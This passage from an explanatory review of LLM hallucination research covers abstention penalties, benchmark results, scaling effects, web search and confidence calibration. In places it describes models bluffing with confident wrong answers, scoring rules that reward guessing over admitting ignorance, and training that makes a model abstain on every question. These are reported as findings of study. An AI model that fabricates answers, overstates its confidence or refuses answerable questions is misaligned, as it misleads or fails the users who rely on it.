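| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) Giving t points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for a lift. When the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer will score better under some penalties, and a model that guesses more will score better under others. Stating the penalty allows one model to adapt and do well under all of them. The team wants developers to add such rules to the main benchmarks because separate hallucination tests have little influence by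 comparison.

To test this, they had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer SimpleQA questions twice and abstain unless the two answers agreed. This simple safeguard lowered the ordinary accuracy of all four models, with Gemini falling from 71% to 61%. Under an open rubric with a penalty of 1, it raised all four scores, with Gemini rising from 0.46 to 0.55. They also report a gain when the rubric set no penalty, but that test used a different procedure, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

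Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better not to answer at all. However, they generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. As the team concedes, ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so a good score under an open rubric may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

### Do models follow the stated rule?

Other tests are less encouraging. Mohamadi's team gave 11 frontier models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, and told them that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question. These results may differ from those of Kalai's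 team partly because SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, where a model has more obvious reason to abstain.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether abstaining more means following the rule. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the wording that Kalai's team had proposed. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the abstention rate, but the rate fell by 5.5 percentage points. When Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain", the abstention rate at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. But with this line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference.

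The models might have misjudged how likely they were to be correct, so Moon also told them the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently. But the finding shows that a high abstention rate can be a response to the wording of the prompt, so a buyer can't conclude from frequent abstentions that a model is taking the stakes into account.

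### Training with a price on errors

If instructions don't work well, developers can put the penalty into the training reward. Mohamadi's team gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one, and trained a separate model for each value of λ. On hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model gave these results:

| Penalty in training (λ) | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
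|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34% |

The small penalty nearly halved the errors and lowered accuracy by one point. The large penalty removed more errors, but the model also withheld about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. There was a similar trade-off on medical exam questions, including a test set from a different source. On logic puzzles, though, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain every time.

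Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain this kind of collapse. Reinforcement learning makes a model's better-rewarded attempts more likely. Once a model abstains on nearly every attempt, it produces almost no right answers to learn from, and the pressure to change fades away. Their remedy is to maximise

(1 − c) · log P(right) + c · log(1 − P(wrong))

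where c, between 0 and 1, sets how much caution the developer wants. The first logarithm falls without limit as right answers disappear, so the model always has a reason to keep solving problems.

Researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter model for five levels of caution, each set by its own phrase in the prompt. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious phrase cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only about 3 points. The model could solve at most about a fifth of these problems, so most of the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with "I don't know", which is still a large gain for a user. The same model also abstained more appropriately on unanswerable questions from other fields, including medicine, when the prompt asked for caution.

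Trained caution can be fragile, however. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to follow stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.75, a threshold not used in training, the model answered 1% of questions. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, the model answered more than 93%. Another model, Qwen2.5, did better with the same training, though in a single run. All of this work used small models and tasks with checkable answers, and Arora's team did not test coding agents or long tasks. The work shows that rewards can teach models to abstain, but not yet that they will keep doing so across the variety of prompts in a hospital or law firm.

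### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that a model free of hallucination is mathematically impossible. In one proof, they list every possible model and every possible input, then define the "truth" so that it differs from the first model's answer on the first input, from the second model's on the second, and so on, which makes every model wrong on at least one input. Another proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, so any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong for infinitely many programs.

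These arguments show that no model can answer every question correctly. They don't show that a model must state falsehoods. In the halting proof the model has to say yes or no, and in the first proof "I don't know" counts as a failure. The first proof also relies on a truth invented to contradict the models, which need not resemble anything a user would ask. (A companion proof, that each model fails infinitely often, has a slip as printed. It assigns input number k to model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it contradicts each model only once. A different numbering would repair it.)

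Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would lack most of a language model's abilities. They also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. This suggests that developers can reduce false statements as far as they like if they accept fewer answers, but that a general assistant that attempts nearly every question will make some false statements.

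Letting a model search for facts eases the trade-off. If a search puts the right birthday into the prompt, the model can answer correctly even if the date was missing from its training text. But when the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still favours guessing, and searching won't necessarily prevent errors in counting or calculation.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a different kind of limit, from the information in the input. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone sees the input X, measured in bits, and H(Y|X) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The "reliability ceiling" is

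R* = 1 − H(Y|X)/H(Y)

No model of any size can exceed the ceiling on accuracy set by its input, because processing an input can't add information about the answer that the input lacks. Majumdar divides the gap between this ceiling and an accuracy of 1 into two parts. More context, such as retrieved documents or a clearer question, can remove the first part, but the second comes from matters of taste and can't be removed. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have only the removable part, so their ceiling can in principle rise to 1.

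The ceiling, R*, is not a maximum accuracy. Suppose the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions split evenly, and the input always makes one answer 90% likely. Then R* is only about 0.53, yet a model can be right 90% of the time. The formula also doesn't measure what a model has learned. A question about a named person's birthday has one right answer, so the ceiling is 1, even for a base model that has never seen the date and will almost certainly get it wrong. The one-off bound deals with such gaps in the training text, while Majumdar's limit concerns information missing from the question.

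The two gaps call for different remedies. A model that lacks a rare fact may do better with more training data or a search tool. But if a patient's record lacks the test result that would settle a diagnosis, a larger model can't supply it, and someone has to order the test.

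## Do larger models make fewer factual errors?

Larger models can store more facts, which should reduce factual errors. Although some early tests found that larger models made more errors, later tests mostly find that accuracy rises with size. But a larger model isn't necessarily better at declining to answer when it lacks the relevant facts.

### When larger models did worse

In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that have popular but false answers, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tested GPT-2, GPT-3, the open models GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and a question-answering model based on Google's T5. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, calls this inverse scaling, meaning that larger models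 do worse at a task, and attributes it to the models imitating human misconceptions.

Larger models did not keep doing worse on every test. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that Gopher models scored near guessing on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA until they reached 280 billion parameters, when the score rose to more than 20 points above guessing. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022) re-examined 11 tasks on which larger models had done worse. With the much larger PaLM included, scores on six of the tasks fell and then rose again as model size increased, and only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but improved a great deal after training on human feedback.

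In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models from three families, OpenAI's GPT (up to GPT-4), Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM. The tasks included addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. The larger models, and those with more post-training, got more answers right. But the later models tended to give a plausible wrong answer where early models had often avoided the question. They also made mistakes on questions that people find easy, so users would have to check answers at every level of difficulty.

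GPT-4 dates from 2023, and none of the models in that study reasoned at length before answering. Developers have since partly reversed the trend towards models declining fewer questions. GPT-5-mini, for example, left most SimpleQA questions unanswered. It is harder to say whether today's models have a range of easy questions they can be relied on to answer correctly, because benchmark makers tend to remove questions that most models already get right.

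### Two measures that rank models differently

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers current models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues drew its original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics, in areas including law, health and software engineering (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

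Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate covers only the remaining questions:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. Of the 80 answers it gave, 25% were wrong. Its net score, the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong, is 40.

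Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in late 2026 on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). These figures imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 57%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, was next at 8%. The table compares Fable 5.2 and the example above with two hypothetical models that have low hallucination rates.

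| | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 25% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% | 67 |
| Cautious large model (invented) | 60 | 2 | 38 | 5% | 3% | 58 |
| Cautious small model (invented) | 5 | 8 | 87 | 8% | 62% | −3 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate in the table, but its answers are more dependable than those of the small example model because it answers far more questions correctly. The small model has a low rate only because it declines to answer nearly every question, and most of the answers it does give are wrong. A hallucination rate therefore means little without the model's accuracy.

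The choice between Fable 5.2 and the cautious large model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses L points, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12L and the cautious model scores 60 − 2L, so the cautious model scores higher when L exceeds 1.9. In medicine or law, a wrong answer can easily do more than twice as much harm as a right one does good. Gemini 4 Carbon may be a real example of such a cautious model, since Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that it answers at least 45% of the questions correctly.

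A model update can also improve one measure while worsening the other. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on the older set of questions, Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Their net scores were level. Wrong answers rose only from about 22 to about 24 per 100 questions. The hallucination rate rose by nine points partly because it covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and the newer model had fewer of these.

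Artificial Analysis publishes some of the test's questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the two sets gave almost identical net scores, so developers don't seem to have gained by training on the public ones. But the questions are short, and version 1.1 leaves out those that models had mastered, so it can't measure how often models fail on easy ones. The leading models also differ in much more than size, and their developers mostly don't publish their sizes.

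Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a strong relationship between size and accuracy among models with published weights. In June it took Fable 5's high accuracy as a hint that the model was larger than Anthropic's earlier public ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models have improved on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by recognising which facts they lack.

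Gemini's results suggest that developers can change a model's hallucination rate quickly. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on the benchmark but had a hallucination rate of 88%, as The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* (2025). A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon had rates of 4% on a revised set of questions. Post-training that stopped penalising abstention is a likelier cause of such a large fall than size alone.

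### Concepts that don't exist

Asking a model about something that nobody could know is a more direct test of whether it recognises what it doesn't know. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 terms and names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated, and counted every reply as a hallucination unless the model abstained. When asked where the Delta Air train crash happened, Google's Gemma 3 placed it in North Tarrytown, New York.

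The comparison by model size used subsets of the invented terms and names. The table gives simple averages over the four kinds of question.

| Model | Parameters | Hallucinations on terms | Hallucinations on names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 1.7 billion | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 | 14 billion | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 10% | 27% |
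| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 22% | 21% |

Qwen 3 models improved steadily with size up to 14 billion parameters, then got much worse. The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one only on questions about whether a term exists.

These reversals are weaker evidence about size than they look, because the models differ in other ways too. The two Llama models come from different releases. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba post-trained the Qwen versions with up to 14 billion parameters to copy the outputs of larger Qwen models, while the 32-billion version went through the full sequence of reinforcement learning. The jump at 32 billion may therefore come from the training method. Whether the cause is size or training, a buyer may find that the biggest model in a range bluffs more than the smaller ones.

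Scoring is unusually straightforward because there is no true answer about an invented concept. A web search suggested that 4.6% of the concepts in a checked sample were real, but removing those didn't change the findings. The main weakness is that a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question. Jung and Gonen checked for this with common real concepts and found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their good performance came from a general reluctance to answer.

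Models hallucinated more often when the question assumed that something exists. The six models that answered the full set hallucinated in 16% of replies when asked whether something exists, but in 33% when asked what it means. Newer commercial models had the same weakness. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 6% to 42% on the invented terms. A lawyer who half-remembers the name of a doctrine is more likely to ask what it means than whether it is real.

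Specialised training didn't reliably reduce hallucinations. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for Mistral.

The test with invented concepts matters mainly if it predicts how models behave on rare real ones. Jung and Gonen found that abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare concepts (0.78) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). Even with a strong correlation, the abstention rates can differ. In a smaller experiment with 350 questions, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, found that models abstained more readily on made-up papers and artworks than on obscure real ones. They suggest that obscure real items leave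 a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. If so, a model may do better on invented concepts than on rare diseases or little-cited cases.

### Errors that multiply within an answer

Most of the tests so far ask for a short reply. In a long reply, the model predicts each statement from the text before it, so an early mistake can lead to others. Chakrabarti measured this in three open model families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3, at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote long answers to factual prompts, and Claude checked each claim using web search. Chakrabarti then estimated the error rate at the start of an answer and how much it had risen by the end. The table shows the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of prompts on many topics. The last column is the product of the two before it.

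| Parameters | Supported claims overall | Errors at the start | Relative rise by the end | Errors at the end (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37% | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 52% | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 59% | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 65% | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 69% | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 75% | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The table suggests that larger models are more accurate throughout an answer, but that their opening sentences give too favourable an impression of the rest. The paper opens with the claim that "Bigger language models are less reliable", based on the relative rise in errors shown in the fourth column. But a relative rise is bound to look large when the starting rate is low. In percentage points, the rise was about 9 for the smallest model, 23 at 4 billion parameters and 17 at 32 billion. The last column indicates that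 the largest model was still making fewer errors than the smaller ones at the end of an answer, although its figures are approximate because Chakrabarti estimated the start and the rise with different statistical models.

Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters was also less likely than the version with 0.6 billion to follow one unsupported claim with another, although the first unsupported claim raised its error rate by a larger factor. In the smaller model, 74% of claims were unsupported after a supported claim and about 80% after an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.08. In the larger model, the rates were 29% and about 50%, a ratio of 1.71.

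Chakrabarti's explanation compares the model's probability for each possible next token, p_M, with the probability from a stronger model, p_O:

δ = log p_M − log p_O

The average squared disagreement splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The average of δ reflects a general gap in knowledge, and its variance reflects how unevenly the two models disagree across candidate tokens. Both parts were smaller in larger Qwen3 models, but the variance shrank more slowly, so its share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. When the disagreement is uneven, the model occasionally picks a token that the stronger model would have rejected, and the rest of the answer builds on it.

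To test this, Chakrabarti intervened as models generated answers, making tokens with an unusual δ less likely at points of strong disagreement while keeping the average δ fixed. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. But the adjustment still uses the probabilities the stronger model assigns to individual tokens, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. The method also requires running the stronger model at the same time, so it is not yet a practical way to reduce errors.

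Nobody checked Claude's verdicts by hand, and the models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The trend also isn't perfectly regular. On two of the three benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a smaller share of its claims supported than the 14-billion version did, again possibly because of its different post-training.

Increasing a model's size mainly adds knowledge. This lowers the error rate on most factual questions, by enough to outweigh the faster compounding of errors in the models that Chakrabarti tested. How a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer depends more on post-training, and a larger or newer model can do worse.

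### How much web search helps

Web search nearly solves the problem of missing facts on short questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of that test's questions are faulty. They built HalluHard because professional questions are rarely so simple.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge looks up each source, reading the full text where it can. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, where citations are uncommon, a whole response fails if it uses a software package or function that doesn't exist.

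Without search, larger models had lower average failure rates. The rate fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5, and from 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. Haiku did poorly even though Artificial Analysis (2025) had found that it had the lowest hallucination rate, 28%, on AA-Omniscience when that benchmark launched. Abstaining is a good way to do well on AA-Omniscience, but Fan and colleagues found that models abstain far less when they write long answers, so a low hallucination rate on short questions doesn't guarantee a low rate in a memo.

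The table shows the failure rates of two models from late 2025 with and without web search.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Research questions | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Programming | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 54% | 38% |

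Search halved Opus's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But it didn't help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Opus in programming, so a gain in one field doesn't guarantee a gain in another.

These percentages overstate how much of what the models wrote was false, because a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a failure and the questions deliberately draw on niche knowledge. On about 120 claims from ten responses to research questions, the judge agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time about whether a source supported the claim, while the humans agreed with each other 93% of the time. That agreement is high enough to trust the large drops on research and medical questions, but not a difference of two or three points.

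In the three fields with citations, failure rates rose in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a model's first answer reappeared later. In programming, the failure rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce failures. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 failed on 46% of claims with no reasoning, 29% with low effort, 34% with medium and 26% with high. It also cited more sources as the effort increased.

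More recent models may do better with search. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that errors fell by 55% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro on a test that allows search, and by 35% on one that relies on memory. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often declined to answer questions about invented concepts, probably because the search found nothing, but they didn't measure the effect. They also point out that search may work less well in other languages and that privacy or security rules can forbid it in health care and other sensitive settings.

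Search also changes which errors remain. On HalluHard's research questions, it cut the rate of bad references from 39% to 7% for Opus and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. Claims that the cited source didn't support remained much more common, falling from 84% to 30% for Opus and from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2, partly because the models couldn't open many of the papers they had found. Someone who checks only that a cited paper exists will therefore miss most of the remaining errors. To catch them, they have to open the paper and look for the passage that supports the claim.

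## Does a model's confidence show when it is right?

Few doctors or lawyers have time to open every paper a model cites. A confidence score could show them which answers to check first, but only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. There are several ways to get such a score, and they often disagree, so it helps to know how researchers evaluate them.

### Calibration and discrimination on one example

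Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 480 (80%) are right, and 400 answers at 60% confidence, of which 200 (50%) are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The example gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10, so the model's confidence is off by ten percentage points on average.

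The Brier score compares the confidence f in each answer with the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The score, where lower is better, is therefore (480 × 0.01 + 120 × 0.81 + 200 × 0.16 + 200 × 0.36)/1,000 = 0.206.

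The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example has 680 right answers and 320 wrong ones, which make 217,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 480 × 200 = 96,000 pairs, and 480 × 120 + 200 × 200 = 97,600 pairs are ties:

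AUROC = (96,000 + 97,600/2)/217,600 ≈ 0.67

A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose the model gives the same answers but reports 68% confidence in each. It is perfectly calibrated, because 68% of the answers are right. But the figure doesn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones, just as the 95% on every court date didn't help the tenants' advice office.

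| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.206 | 0.67 |
| Always 68% | 0 | 0.218 | 0.50 |
| 80% or 50% | 0 | 0.196 | 0.67 |

In the last row, ten points have been subtracted from every figure. This removes the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, note that standard recalibration methods have this limit because they only rescale the figures. A user with enough graded answers can correct poor calibration without changing the model, but correcting poor discrimination requires a better source of confidence.

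The Brier score combines the two properties. The 0.206 in the first row is 0.218, the score from always reporting the average accuracy, minus 0.022 for partly separating right answers from wrong ones, plus 0.010 for poor calibration. A buyer can't tell from the Brier score alone which of the two needs work.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

On a multiple-choice question, the probability a model assigns to the letter B measures its confidence in that answer. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" split the probability of one answer among them. A 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic addresses this with a method called P(True), which shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the measure of confidence. Many commercial services don't give users these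 probabilities.

When a chatbot gives its confidence as a percentage, that percentage is generated text like the rest of its answer, and it may not match the probabilities that produced the answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can correctly repeat that a coin lands heads 70% of the time but don't produce heads at that rate when asked to simulate the flips. Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, found that a different prompt cut the calibration error of OpenAI's o3 on one dataset from 24% to 9% without changing its accuracy.

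A third method is to ask the same question many times and group the answers by meaning. The share of the largest group serves as the confidence. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, measures the spread across all the groups:

H = −Σ p_k · log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of answers with meaning k. Suppose a model says in five runs out of ten that a bridge opened in 1931. If the other five all say 1932, the entropy is 1 bit. If they give five different years, it is about 2.2 bits, although the largest group is 50% in both cases. Hu and colleagues call the first kind of figure confidence and the second uncertainty. Confidence in a particular answer helps a user decide whether to accept it, while the overall spread helps decide whether the model should answer at all or look something up. Neither catches a myth that the model repeats in all ten runs, since the entropy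 is then zero.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) whether an answer is right. Training a probe requires graded answers, and an outside user can't build one for a closed model.

### What post-training does to calibration

Kadavath's team found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 lost calibration in post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same in six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The table averages their calibration errors on MMLU.

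| Source of confidence | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about five points but made the confidence figures less reliable. For the letter probabilities, the chat format accounted for less than a fifth of this decline. The errors in the last three rows look extreme partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options separately, so three quarters of the answers the models judged were wrong. A model that tends to judge any answer correct does very badly on such a test.

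The team then showed models the same answers either as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. Models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with words. Users can take advantage of this by pasting an answer into a new message as if it were theirs and asking how likely it is to be right. In the experiment, presenting answers as the user's lowered the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. But most of the answers were wrong, so lowering confidence in all of them would also improve calibration. The result therefore doesn't show that the trick helps models tell wrong answers from right ones.

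Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether calibration on multiple-choice letters extends to the meaning of free-text answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

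Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly all the tests, though nobody had trained them to be. More accurate models were no better calibrated, and models with under a billion parameters also did well, so this kind of calibration is emergent only in the broad sense.

The proposed explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary training keeps base models roughly calibrated, because a miscalibrated model could easily lower its penalty. Suppose that on some group of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, which is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty for choosing between that meaning and all others is

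−0.6 · ln 0.7 − 0.4 · ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model scaled down the probability of every phrasing of that answer until the total was 60%, the penalty would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They have only partial proofs that training finds these adjustments, but the experiments are consistent with it.

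An adjustment like this has to start with the first word of the answer, so the model must already have some information about which answer it is likely to give. With a chain of thought, the answer depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. As the theory predicts, base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics lost their calibration. They became underconfident because the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual runs reached a wrong one.

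Post-training can also break the mechanism by replacing the penalty with a reward. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the version trained further on worked examples, which keeps the original penalty, was better calibrated than the version trained on preferences between answers. Rewards that favour guessing over "I don't know" also encourage overconfidence. Nearly all the products people use are post-trained, and many also reason at length, so good calibration in a base model is weak evidence that these products are well calibrated.

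### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compares the stated confidence of 11 commercial and open models with their accuracy on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the hardest sets, such as logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, but underconfident on easy science questions, a pattern psychologists also find in people.

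The LifeEval test varies the difficulty of its questions without changing the subject. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, models gave an average probability of 34%, while the true figure was just under 10%.

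On LifeEval, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 3 guessed almost equally well, with an average chance of being right of 54% and 53%. But o3's stated confidence averaged 54%, while Haiku's averaged 80%. Haiku's confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty. The five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the six ordinary chat models.

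This is compatible with the finding that reasoning disrupts calibration, because the two results rest on different measures. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by agreement between samples. LifeEval uses the percentage a model states on questions where it can work out the odds, which it can seldom do for a lawyer's question.

If a model's confidence follows its accuracy only loosely, it won't fall far enough on hard questions or rise far enough on easy ones. Measured calibration therefore depends heavily on how hard the test is. A model that looks well calibrated on a mixed exam may be badly overconfident on the difficult cases where a specialist would want help.

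Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme case. It has 2,500 expert-level questions, written by nearly 1,000 contributors. When the exam launched in January 2025, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reported accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80% for every model. The error here is a root mean square:

RMS error = √(Σ (n_b/N) · (accuracy_b − confidence_b)²)

which counts large gaps more heavily than ECE does. The table combines results from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, with late-2026 figures from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column gives the error of a model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% confidence every time.

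| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
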